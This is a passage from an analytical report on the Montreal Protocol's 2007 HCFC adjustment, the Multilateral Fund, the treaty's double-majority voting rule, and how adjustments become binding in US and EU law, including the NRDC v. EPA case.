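The governments therefore negotiated without a reliable estimate of the cost. They had the required assessment, but its economic section gave little detail on the question that worried developing countries most. Estimates of the benefit also varied widely. EIA expected the change to prevent emissions equivalent to 2 to 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, put the figure at 16 billion tonnes through 2040, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin cited a range of 18 to 30 billion.

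Several governments used the gaps to argue for delay. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, given the growth of Asian cities and the lack of substitutes. Japan argued that controlling leaks would do as much good. The European Community replied that substitutes existed for most uses. Kuwait did obtain a separate decision asking TEAP to study how well HCFC substitutes work in particular climates and in unusual places such as certain mines.

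### The week in Montreal

The president of the meeting set up a contact group on the Monday, with co-chairs from the Netherlands and Georgia. Any party could attend the first session. From Tuesday to Friday, a smaller group of parties met in private and called in staff from the Multilateral Fund and TEAP for advice.

The parties argued mostly about money, the baseline and the size of the cuts. The United States suggested 2008 and 2009 as the baseline years for developing countries, while many of those countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later. When consumption is growing, a later baseline allows a country to use more. If a country's consumption grew by a fifth between 2005 and the new baseline years, a limit of 65 per cent of the new baseline would allow 78 per cent of what it used in 2005. EIA had wanted 2005 itself as the baseline, partly because countries had already reported their figures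 for that year. A baseline in the future also gives a country a reason to use more in the meantime.

Early on Friday evening the group reached a compromise. Developing countries got 2009 and 2010 as their baseline and accepted larger cuts in return. Both end dates, 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, matched the American proposal.

China mattered most, as the largest producer of HCFCs and the main opponent of speeding up the schedule. It was more flexible than some delegates had expected, and in return it secured commitments on funding and access to substitutes. Russia said it would find the schedule difficult, particularly because it could not draw on the fund, but did not actively oppose it. Determined opposition from either country could have prevented consensus.

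The HCFC proposals could also have been postponed for lack of time. The full meeting adopted the package that same evening and closed at 10:54 pm. The parties never discussed a separate item on the Protocol's future because its contact group ran out of time, so they moved it to the 2008 meeting. Bargaining in private made an agreement easier to reach, but most governments had only a few hours to examine the full text of limits that would bind them for decades.

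### The schedule before and after

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* gives the new steps as reductions from the baseline. The table shows what remains, as the percentage of its baseline that a country may consume:

| From | Developed, old | Developed, new | Developing, old | Developing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 25 | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 35 | 25 | No limit | 100 |
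| 2015 | 10 | 10 | No limit | 90 |
| 2016 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 2020 | 0.5, for servicing only | 0, plus 0.5 for servicing | 100 | 65 |
| 2025 | 0.5, for servicing only | 0, plus 0.5 for servicing | 100 | 32.5 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0, plus an average of 2.5 for servicing |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The servicing allowances exist because equipment bought before the ban stays in use after it starts. Someone who buys an air conditioner in 2029 may need to refill it in 2035, and without the allowance might have to scrap it. For developing countries, the 2.5 per cent is an average over ten years, so they can use more in the early years, while most of the old machines are still running.

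Delegates described the agreement as bringing the phase-out forward by ten years. This overstates the change to developed countries' consumption, which the old schedule already limited to 0.5 per cent of baseline from 2020. The only real tightening was to the 2010 consumption limit, which was lowered from 35 per cent to 25. The limits on their production changed more, because until 2007 the treaty had only frozen production, and now it had to fall in the same steps as consumption. Developed countries could still make extra HCFCs, up to 10 per cent of their baseline until 2020, to meet developing countries' basic needs.

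Most of the effect fell on developing countries, which under the old schedule faced no cut between the freeze in 2016 and the ban in 2040. Under the old limits, a country with a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes could have consumed 24,000 tonnes from 2016 to 2039. The new limits allow it 3,600 tonnes from 2016 to 2019, 3,250 from 2020 to 2024, 1,625 from 2025 to 2029 and 250 for servicing in the 2030s. The total is 8,725 tonnes, a cut of almost two thirds. The true cut was probably larger, because the old baseline was consumption in 2015, which in a growing economy would have been higher than the new baseline.

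### Why the bargain needed money

The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990. Developed countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. If an insulating-foam factory has to change gases, the fund can pay for the new equipment and training, but not for the rest of the factory. By 2007 donors had pledged more than $2 billion.

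Article 5(5) of the Protocol provides that developing countries' capacity to meet their limits will depend on effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. A developing country that cannot comply because this help was inadequate can notify the Secretariat, and the parties must then consider what to do. An adjustment without funding would still legally bind developing countries, but it would give them a strong excuse for missing the limits.

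In 2007 the fund's rules were an obstacle because they excluded any factory that had been built since 1995 or had already received money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. Many owners would have had to pay for the new phase-out themselves, including some who had followed the fund's earlier advice. Argentina and Brazil pressed for a legal link between funding and the new limits. In Decision XIX/6 the parties agreed that funding "shall be stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs", and "based on that understanding" they told the Executive Committee to change the rules on newer factories and second conversions.

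This tied the limits to funding less firmly than Argentina and Brazil had sought. The limits went into a legal annex that changed the Protocol's schedules, but the promise of money was only in the accompanying decision, with no sum specified. Donors still had to negotiate an amount every three years.

Another reason for developing countries to accept the new limits was that the fund would have more work to pay for. Their CFC phase-out was due to end in 2010, and some observers feared that donors would then let the fund run down or merge it into the Global Environment Facility, a broader environmental fund.

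### The replenishment of 2026

Donors and recipients still argue over wording agreed in 2007. When governments wrote the instructions for TEAP's latest funding study in November 2025, some objected to the word "stable" because it might raise false expectations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Others suggested "predictable". The governments kept "stable", which the previous instructions had also used.

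A year later in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 after talks that ran into the early hours of 7 November. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier years. The total is about 57 per cent of the low end of TEAP's updated estimate and 41 per cent of the high end. For the previous three years, the parties had agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount in the fund's history.

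Donors had begun arguing for a low figure at the July working group. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted TEAP to base its estimates on countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum they are allowed. Australia and the United States said that the last replenishment had far exceeded the need. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the fund to match the needs TEAP had identified.

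The donors had a point, since the fund had a large unspent balance and TEAP conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join. But money can also go unspent because national plans take a long time to prepare, so the balance does not prove that $695 million is enough. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, but if it turns out not to be, developing countries will have good reason not to accept tighter HFC limits in exchange for another promise of sufficient funding.

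### Small changes in 2018 and a quiet review in 2025

The 2007 negotiators agreed to review the 0.5 per cent servicing allowance in 2015 and the 2.5 per cent allowance in 2025, and to consider by 2015 whether developed countries would need exemptions for essential uses.

In 2018 the parties used Article 2(9) to loosen the control on HCFCs slightly. TEAP had found that developed countries would still need small amounts after 2020 in laboratories, for servicing fire-protection equipment and in a few niche uses. The adjustments adopted through the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* kept these countries' allowance at 0.5 per cent but let them use it for existing fire-protection equipment, for solvents in making rocket engines and for medical sprays that treat burns, as well as for servicing refrigeration and air conditioning.

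The review for developing countries led to no adjustment. In July 2025 the working group agreed to keep the 2.5 per cent allowance and concluded that this needed no formal decision.

Neither the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's list of issues at the July 2026 working group nor the Secretariat's account of the decisions in Kigali that November includes a proposal to adjust the schedule for HCFCs or for HFCs, where the case for faster cuts is more topical. A proposal would have had to reach all parties by early May to be in time for the Kigali meeting.

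Governments have instead discussed moving faster within the existing HFC limits. The funding study they ordered in 2025 was to include scenarios in which some developing countries voluntarily cut HFCs ahead of schedule. Two days after the Kigali meeting closed, ministers, companies and campaigners met in the same city to renew their commitment to implementing the Kigali Amendment faster, according to RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026). Kaur and colleagues want governments to go further and start thinking about strengthening the phase-down itself.

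At least one government has already asked the parties to keep the phase-down of HFCs and not turn it into a phase-out. In July 2026 its delegate told the working group that some patients cannot tolerate the new inhaler gases and will still need HFC-134a after 2030.

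## Voting rules and who can be outvoted

The parties adopted the HCFC package of 2007 by consensus. In treaty meetings, consensus means that no party formally objects when the chair puts a decision forward, so a government can let through something it dislikes. At Kigali in 2016, for example, Indonesia wanted the HFC freeze for most developing countries to start in 2025 instead of 2024. Indonesia's delegate promised not to block consensus but asked for the meeting's report to record the country's position, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). Thailand and Cambodia made similar statements.

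Article 2(9)(c) requires the parties to "make every effort" to reach consensus on an adjustment. Once they have exhausted those efforts, they can vote "as a last resort". The article does not specify who decides when efforts have been exhausted, so a government that expects to lose a vote could keep asking for more talks.

### Counting a double majority

To pass, a proposal needs the support of at least two thirds of the parties that vote, including a majority of the voting Article 5 parties and a majority of the other voting parties. Suppose 150 parties vote, 105 of them Article 5 parties. The total is realistic, since UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) lists just under 150 parties at Kigali.

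| Group | Votes cast | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | 150 | 100 | 51 |
| Article 5 parties | 105 | 53 | 53 |
| Other parties | 45 | 23 | 23 |

Twenty-three of the 45 non-Article 5 parties can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 127 parties support. The Vienna Convention lets the European Union cast its members' votes for them in matters within its powers. The EU has 27 members, none of them an Article 5 party, so it could block this proposal alone.

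The requirement for a separate majority of Article 5 parties adds nothing when they outnumber the other parties by more than two to one, as they now do. If 105 Article 5 parties and 45 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes to pass. Even if all 45 others vote yes, it needs 55 Article 5 votes, more than the 53 that make a majority of that group. And 51 Article 5 parties can block it without being a majority of their group. The double majority therefore now mainly protects developed countries.

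Only yes and no votes count, so abstentions lower the number of yes votes a proposal needs. If 15 of the 45 other parties abstained, the yes votes needed within that group would fall from 23 to 16, and the no votes needed to block the proposal there would fall from 23 to 15. Missing credentials, the documents that authorise delegates to act for their governments, can also reduce the number of voters. By the Friday afternoon at Kigali, only 95 of the 142 countries present had approved credentials. The other 47 took part provisionally, and the Secretariat warned that parties without credentials could lose their vote at future meetings. If only those 95 had voted on an adjustment, 64 yes votes would have been enough for a two-thirds majority.

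### The 1987 rule

The original Protocol also required support from two thirds of the parties voting, but instead of separate majorities, it required the supporters to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of controlled substances. The Ozone Secretariat reproduces this wording in its text of the London Amendment. That total included consumption by parties that did not vote, so a large consumer could make a proposal harder to pass by staying away.

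The United States and the European Community each accounted for very roughly 27 per cent of world consumption in the late 1980s, and Japan and the Soviet Union for about 10 per cent each. If every country had joined, the United States and the Community could have blocked any adjustment together, though not alone, because the remaining countries would have represented only 46 per cent of consumption. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union would have had 47 per cent, just too little to block. But the rule counted only the parties' consumption. If the parties had accounted for 80 per cent of the world total, these three countries would have held almost 59 per cent of the parties' consumption, enough to block an adjustment.

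Developing countries' share of consumption was too small to block a proposal, so they needed more than a third of the votes. This was difficult while few of them had joined. In a hypothetical early meeting of 40 developed and 20 developing countries, the developed countries could have adopted an adjustment without any votes from the developing countries. Under the present rule, they would also need votes from 11 of those 20.

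Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, links the change to a new concern in London for developing countries with low consumption. The parties adopted the same double majority for decisions about the new fund, so neither donors nor recipients could control it alone. Developed countries had reason to agree because they wanted large developing countries to join. The fund was to start with $160 million for three years and could grow to $240 million if countries such as India and China became parties. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million.

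The consumption rule would also eventually have let the countries still using CFCs veto a faster phase-out, because developed countries' share of total consumption would have shrunk almost to nothing as they stopped using CFCs. Weighting votes by computing power in an AI agreement could create a similar problem.

The 1987 text had one safeguard that the present adjustment rule lacks. Its cut in CFCs to 50 per cent of 1986 levels would apply automatically from 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of total consumption, chose to cancel it (Official Journal of the European Communities). Tightening a limit required the support of parties representing only half of consumption, so it was harder to cancel this cut than to go beyond it. Article 2(9) now requires the same majorities for loosening a limit as for tightening it.

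Changing the voting rule required the London Amendment, which bound only the parties that ratified it. By September 1999, only 136 of the Protocol's 170 parties had ratified it. Strictly speaking, the other 34 had agreed only to the old rule, so a contested vote could have started a dispute about which rule applied. By 2016 every party had ratified the amendment, so the problem no longer exists.

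### Whether the parties have ever voted

The Protocol's parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. In November 2025 Grist, an American environmental news outlet, reported that they had not voted on anything until 2016. If that is right, they adopted every adjustment from 1990 to 2007 by consensus. There is also no sign of a vote on the small changes to the HCFC rules in 2018.

Grist does not specify what the parties voted on in 2016. It was probably not the Kigali Amendment, because IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs* describes that as a consensus decision. Even if it was, the vote would not show how the adjustment rule works, because a country outvoted on an amendment can decline to ratify it.

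The power to bind a party that votes no has existed since 1989 without any clear case of its use. The Protocol's record shows that states comply with adjustments they allowed to pass, but not whether a government would comply with one it had opposed to the end.

### Consensus under the threat of a vote

A voting rule can affect negotiations even if nobody uses it. Suppose ten governments oppose a proposal and know they would lose a vote. If they refuse to compromise, the majority can adopt the proposal without them, so they do better to accept a concession while one is on offer. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because "there is a threat of a vote".

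The UN climate talks have run without the threat of a vote since 1991, when Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies blocked a rule that would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Parties to the climate convention still need consensus, even to adopt a voting rule. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, support was growing for letting a double majority of donors and recipients decide financial questions. The United States and some EU countries insisted on consensus, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, although they had accepted a similar double majority for the ozone fund five years earlier.

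The Climate Home News opinion article *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* argues that a voting rule would almost certainly have produced much stronger language in climate decisions. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* describes a similar problem in the plastics negotiations, where 184 countries struggled to agree and could not fall back on a two-thirds vote.

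The climate talks differ from the ozone talks in more than their voting rules, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Replacing refrigerants threatened far fewer interests than replacing coal, oil and gas, and many chemical companies could sell the substitutes. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who supports voting in the climate talks, told Grist that the lack of voting is not the main reason for their slow progress.

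The ozone talks give mixed evidence on whether agreement depends on the threat of being outvoted. In 2007 China could not have blocked the HCFC adjustment with its single vote, but the other parties still gave it commitments on funding and technology because they needed the largest producer to carry out the cuts as well as accept them. At Kigali, a vote could not have bound an unwilling country, and the parties still reached consensus. This suggests that agreement is possible without a threat to bind the minority, although the Kigali negotiations took seven years.

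A powerful country can also threaten to leave. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, suggest that this may be why some powerful states accept rules that let a majority bind everyone. A large producer can badly damage a treaty by leaving, so the others have reason to make concessions to it even when they have the votes. The threat of a vote is therefore likely to work best on small groups of holdouts whose departure would do little harm.

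Winning a vote may not settle the matter either. In 2025 more than 60 countries in the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, voted to approve a new emissions target, with 16 against and 24 abstaining. The Trump administration opposed the measure and intervened, and governments then postponed the final adoption vote for a year.

A voting rule is also hard to add later. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed amending the climate convention to add one. Three quarters of the parties could have adopted the amendment, but it never gained enough support. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (2025), Petri and Karlas judged a move to majority voting highly unlikely, mainly because reform itself needs consensus. The ozone negotiators avoided this problem by including a voting rule in the original Protocol.

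### How unusual the rule is

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. They found rules for making amendments in 335 of them, with 491 separate procedures, because some treaties have one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes. They sorted nearly all of these into four types by how much control each state keeps:

| Type | What an unwilling party can do | Procedures | Share | Average amendments per treaty |
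|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Stop the change for everyone | 166 | 33.8% | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Stop its adoption, or let it pass and stay unbound | 100 | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Stay unbound, but not stop the others | 193 | 39.3% | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | Accept the change or leave the treaty | 30 | 6.1% | 1.40 |

The Soft Majority type includes procedures that let states opt out of a change and procedures that bind only the states that ratify it. This type is the most common, and treaties that use it have had the most amendments. That does not prove that letting states stay out makes change easier, because these treaties also tend to have more members and often use the procedure for technical annexes.

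In 14 of the 30 Hard Majority procedures, a state that does not accept a change automatically leaves the treaty. The other 16 can bind a state that never agreed to the change, unless it withdraws. Most of these cover minor matters or states with little at stake. For example, the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests can bind an unwilling member to an amendment, but each of its original parties has a veto, and they were the only members then able to carry out such tests. A few procedures allow a majority to impose more serious obligations. Under the Abidjan Convention, which protects the coast of West and Central Africa, a two-thirds vote can impose them without ratification. Bélanger and Morin found that none of the treaties with these stronger procedures had ever been amended.

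Bélanger and Morin's survey probably does not count Article 2(9), the Protocol's adjustment procedure. They looked for procedures to amend a treaty or its annexes, and the Protocol treats adjustments separately. They mention the Protocol's annexes but not its adjustment procedure. The parties have used this binding majority procedure repeatedly to set serious limits, which does not fit the survey's conclusion that such procedures are mostly minor or unused. Counting it would raise the number of such procedures from 16 to 17, so they would still be rare.

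Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have Hard Veto procedures and less likely to have Hard Majority ones. China is more often a party to treaties with Soft Majority procedures. This does not show that China is more willing to lose a vote, because under those procedures a state can still avoid being bound by a change it opposes. China has also mostly joined large agreements, where Soft Majority procedures are common. The pattern suggests that the United States and Russia prefer to keep a veto, but both belong to the Montreal Protocol, so they do not always insist on one.

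### What happens when states can stay out

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, shows the drawback of letting each state decide whether to accept new controls. It began with 12 chemicals, and its parties later added others. Bélanger and Morin report that Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11. As a result, a chemical may be controlled in one of these countries but not in another.

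Even one state's rejection of an amendment can affect many relationships. Six states form 15 pairs. If one state rejects the amendment, the old rules still apply in its five pairs. If two reject it, the old rules apply in nine pairs, even though two thirds of the states have accepted the new ones. This matters most for trade rules, because the exporter and importer need to apply the same limit.

The Montreal Protocol itself uses an opt-out procedure for a less central task. Article 4 required the parties to list products containing CFCs or halons, such as some refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from countries outside the treaty. A party that objected to the list in time did not have to apply the ban.

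Opt-outs would have done more damage to the limits themselves. If the largest producers could have opted out of the 2007 adjustment, their factories could have kept supplying HCFCs while others closed. A binding rule legally prohibits this, but it works only if the outvoted states stay in the treaty and comply.

### The dispute over consent

International law normally requires a state's consent before a treaty can bind it. Defenders of the adjustment procedure argue that each party gave that consent when it joined, knowing which chemicals the limits covered, that the limits could change, and how many votes a change would need. On this view, a party that loses a vote is bound by the result because it had already accepted the voting rules.

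The opposing view is that consent to a procedure is not enough to justify new duties. One government can ratify a treaty, and a later one can face much stricter limits that it never agreed to. Bélanger and Morin cite the concern that states with few diplomats might not be able to follow every negotiation. The right to withdraw offers limited protection, because a country that leaves the Protocol faces its restrictions on trade with non-parties.

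The United States raised an objection of this kind in 1982 to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provided for a conference to review the rules for mining the deep seabed. If the conference failed to agree within five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt and ratify changes that would bind all of them. President Reagan said this was incompatible with the American treaty process, which requires the Senate's consent. Yet his administration signed the Montreal Protocol five years later, and Gallagher notes that its adjustment clause seems to have attracted little attention from negotiators.

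The two clauses differed in ways that may explain this. The seabed conference could have redesigned a whole system for controlling a future industry, while an adjustment could only change limits on chemicals the Protocol already listed. The United States also had far more influence over adjustments in 1987 than over the seabed conference, because of its share of consumption. But it later ratified the London Amendment, which removed that advantage, so this influence cannot be the whole explanation.

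Older treaties had also let a majority bind states to technical rules. Gallagher cites the 1944 civil aviation convention, for flights over the high seas, and the treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community, for radiation standards. She welcomes the ozone procedure as a modest step beyond consensus, which in her view had often produced weak agreements.

Treaty conferences also make many decisions that states do not individually ratify and cannot opt out of. Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law Makers?*, distinguishes these from changes that need each state's consent, which fit more easily into the traditional sources of international law. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* calls such conferences "international legislatures". An adjustment has a firmer legal basis than many other conference decisions because Article 2(9)(d) expressly makes it binding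 on all parties.

The case for advance consent is strongest when a treaty limits what a majority can do, as the Protocol does by confining adjustments to listed chemicals. But even the Protocol has not fully tested the argument in practice, because every adjustment appears to have passed with governments staying silent when the chair asked for objections, which in effect meant consenting a second time.

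## Making the decision bind at home

When the parties adopt an adjustment, the rules for companies that make or import refrigerant do not change immediately. The adjustment must first enter into force between states, and each state must then apply it through its own law.

### From adoption to entry into force

Article 2(9)(d) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the depositary to notify the parties of an adjustment at once. The adjustment enters into force six months after this notice, unless the decision sets another date.

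The parties adopted the HCFC adjustment on 21 September 2007. The depositary circulated it on 14 November, and it entered into force on 14 May 2008, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), the American rule that applied it. The Protocol requires the depositary to communicate adjustments "forthwith", which in this case took almost eight weeks.

In 1995 the parties chose 5 August 1996 as the date for most of that year's changes to take effect, but 1 January 1997 for methyl bromide, according to the UN's notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). One of the methyl bromide changes lowered its listed ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6. Limits apply to calendar years, so the later date avoided changing the calculation partway through a year.

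A new limit usually starts well after the adjustment enters into force. The HCFC adjustment entered into force in May 2008, and its first tighter limit applied from January 2010, more than a year and a half later. Governments need this time to change their own rules.

### Why companies need a national rule

The Protocol's limits begin with the words "Each Party shall ensure", which puts the duty on governments. If importers together exceed their country's limit, the country has broken the treaty, but the importers have broken the law only if a national rule limited how much each could import. The government therefore has to divide the limit among companies and punish those that exceed their share. The Protocol requires parties to license imports and exports of controlled substances but leaves most other arrangements to them.

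A legislature could pass a new law for every adjustment, which would keep it in control but bring back much of the delay that Article 2(9) removes. Or it could pass one law in advance that requires a regulator to follow the treaty as it changes. The United States mostly took this approach.

### How American law follows the treaty

Congress added ozone provisions to the Clean Air Act in 1990. They define the Montreal Protocol, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2015), to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto". If the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter one governs. The ozone-depleting potentials used in American law must be consistent with the Protocol's, so adjustments to those values carry over too.

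The most important provision, section 606 of the Act, requires EPA to speed up its schedule if the parties change the Protocol to control a substance faster than the Act does (U.S. Code).

Congress had written its own dates into the Act, and the parties soon overtook them. For CFCs, the Act still gives 2000 as the end of production, although a later adjustment moved the Protocol's date to 1996. The gap for HCFCs is wider. The table shows permitted production as a percentage of the baseline, which the Act applies to each producer and the Protocol to the whole country:

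| From | The Act's own schedule | The Protocol since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | No limit | 25 |
| 2015 | 100 | 10 |
| 2020 | 100 | 0, plus 0.5 for servicing |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 |

EPA applied the 2007 adjustment in a rule it published in December 2009, about two weeks before the new limit began. The adjustment lowered the American limit on HCFC consumption for 2010 from 5,334 weighted tonnes to 3,810, compared with a baseline of 15,240.

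The agency turns this national figure into limits on companies by issuing allowances, each covering one kilogram of a particular HCFC in a particular year. An importer needs one consumption allowance per kilogram, and a manufacturer needs a production allowance as well. Each company's allocation is a percentage of its past production or consumption. EPA can issue fewer allowances when the national limit falls. A company that exceeds its allocation breaks federal law.

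The previous rule provided allowances for the two main HCFCs only through 2009. Without new allowances, companies could not have made or imported either gas from January 2010. A late rule would have hurt the companies more than the ozone layer, so they had reason to want it on time.

Before adding a new limit to its regulations, EPA has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court. Anyone can also petition EPA to speed up a schedule. EPA then has 180 days to respond and, if it agrees, a year to issue the rule. Congress has given up its vote on each new limit, but it has kept these domestic procedures and can still change the Act.

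The duty to follow the Protocol applies only when the parties tighten a limit. If they loosen one, the stricter American rule stays until the United States changes it. For example, the 2018 adjustment let developed countries use HCFCs to service existing fire-protection equipment, but American companies still needed domestic permission. A 2020 EPA rule allowed them to import HCFC-123 for that purpose.

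### Freezing the treaty at a date

The Act's general rules would have ended American production of methyl bromide in 2001, four years before the date that the parties set in 1997 for developed countries. In October 1998 Congress barred EPA from ending production before 2005 and told it to follow a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 (U.S. Code).

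Suppose the parties had later moved the end date for methyl bromide production from 2005 to 2003. The treaty would have required the United States to end production in 2003, while its own law required EPA to wait until 2005. EPA could have cited the clause that lets the stricter rule govern, but a court would probably have given priority to the later and more specific provision on methyl bromide. Congress would then have had to pass a new law for the United States to comply with the treaty.

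Freezing the schedule kept Congress in control and gave farmers a date they could plan around. But it also meant the United States could have broken the treaty simply because Congress did nothing. This never happened, because the parties never brought the 2005 date forward.

Congress froze only some of the rules on methyl bromide. It let EPA exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", without specifying the Protocol as of a particular date. This phrase led to the main American court case on the parties' decisions.

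### NRDC v. EPA

The parties had attached conditions to the American exemption for 2005, such as taking existing stocks into account. EPA's rule allowed all the new production and imports that the parties had granted, and the environmental group NRDC sued the agency.

NRDC argued that EPA should have reduced the new supply to account for the stocks companies already held, and should have reserved those stocks for critical uses. It also objected that EPA had not rechecked whether growers could manage with less. In its view, the rule violated the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act.

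The court first had to decide whether NRDC had the right to sue, which required a likely injury to at least one of its members. It initially dismissed the case because it thought the risk was too small. On rehearing, it considered EPA's estimate that the rule gave a person a 1 in 129,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer. An industry group put the chance at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members and could expect two to four of them to develop skin cancer because of the rule, which was enough for the case to go ahead.

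NRDC then lost on the main question in August 2006, when the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' exemption decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The Protocol provides for the parties to agree on critical uses but does not detail the conditions. The court called this an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce in contract cases.

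The court gave the example of a treaty between the United States, Germany and France to save fuel. If representatives of the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the court reasoned, nobody would think American law had changed. It saw the exemption decisions as political commitments of this kind, to be enforced through negotiation.

The court also had constitutional concerns. If the decisions were law, it reasoned, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or let the parties amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court chose a reading of the Act that avoided the constitutional question, without ruling that the Constitution forbids such an arrangement.

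Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed how narrow the ruling was. In an earlier case about an airline's liability for injured passengers, a different court had interpreted an unclear phrase in a treaty using an agreement that airlines made after the treaty. Edwards thought the airline case could not help NRDC because the methyl bromide decisions did not interpret any phrase in the Protocol. Under his opinion, courts could still consider a later decision that clarifies a treaty's wording.

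### What the case left open about adjustments

NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not decide whether adjustments are law in the United States. The case for treating adjustments as law is stronger than it was for the exemption decisions, because the Protocol makes adjustments "binding on all Parties", the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol mentions them, and section 606 requires EPA to act on them when they speed up a schedule.

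Some commentary blurs the distinction between adjustments and exemption decisions. *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power* (Cotter 2008) quotes the Protocol's clause on adjustments as evidence that the exemption decisions were binding. If that clause did cover exemptions, the ruling would also have cast doubt on adjustments.

Cotter's argument about delegation does not depend on this mistake. The Supreme Court accepted in 1825 that Congress can let others "fill up the details" of a law. Cotter argues that the same need for efficiency justifies leaving details to an international body, and points out that EPA is unelected too. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Congress can question EPA's head, cut the agency's budget or rewrite its powers, but has no such control over the Meeting of the Parties.

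Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, made a different criticism in his Opinio Juris piece *NRDC v. EPA*. A decision can bind a country under international law even if the country's courts cannot enforce it, and Hollis thought the court had overlooked this. The other parties had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States, which the court took as a sign that the decisions were only political. Hollis pointed out that the other parties might have thought the United States was complying.

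In a comment on the same post, John Knox asked how the court would treat a claim that EPA had failed to comply with an adjustment. The Protocol's wording makes it very hard to call adjustments mere political commitments. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning might then have to address the constitutional question that the judges avoided.

EPA's 2009 rule suggests how an agency can reduce this risk. Section 606 gives three grounds for speeding up a schedule: scientific evidence of harm, the availability of substitutes, or a faster schedule in the Protocol. Any one of them is enough, but EPA found that all three applied. A court could have upheld the rule on the agency's findings about harm or substitutes, without deciding whether an international meeting can trigger a change in American law.

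That protection would disappear if the agency's findings did not support the adjustment. The hardest case would arise if the other parties outvoted the United States, EPA saw neither a scientific need nor suitable substitutes, and a company challenged the rule. A court would then find it difficult to avoid the constitutional question, and the government could not argue that it had agreed to the new limit.

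### The European Union's approach

The European Union relies more on its legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt ozone regulations that apply directly to companies in every member state. These regulations set their own dates, some stricter than the Protocol's.

When the parties adjusted the Protocol in 2007, EU law was already set to ban sales of newly made HCFCs from 2010, so the tighter consumption limits required little change. But EU law still allowed factories to make HCFCs until 2025, and the adjustment set an end date of 2020. In September 2009 the European Parliament and the Council adopted a new regulation that banned production after 2019.

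European legislators therefore voted on a new date after the parties had agreed to it, while the US EPA made the change without a new vote in Congress. The EU's approach gives elected politicians more control over the rules companies must follow, but they could also put the EU in breach of the treaty by refusing to act or taking too long.

An adjustment still takes the EU much less work than an amendment. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) noted that every member state, as well as the Community itself, had to approve the London Amendment for all its obligations to work properly. An adjustment needs none of these approvals.

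Countries can also copy the Protocol's text into their own laws, but then they have to keep the copy up to date. The *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), from the country's Attorney General's Chambers, contains a version of Article 2(9) that appears to predate the Kigali Amendment, because its list of what the parties may adjust omits global warming potentials. If companies' duties depended on such a copy, an adjustment would not change those duties until the country updated the text.

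### Staying in the treaty without complying

A government that dislikes an adjustment could ignore it and stay in the Protocol. The other parties would respond mainly through the non-compliance procedure. Under UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), another party can submit a complaint with evidence, or the Secretariat can raise a problem it notices while preparing its reports. A party can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

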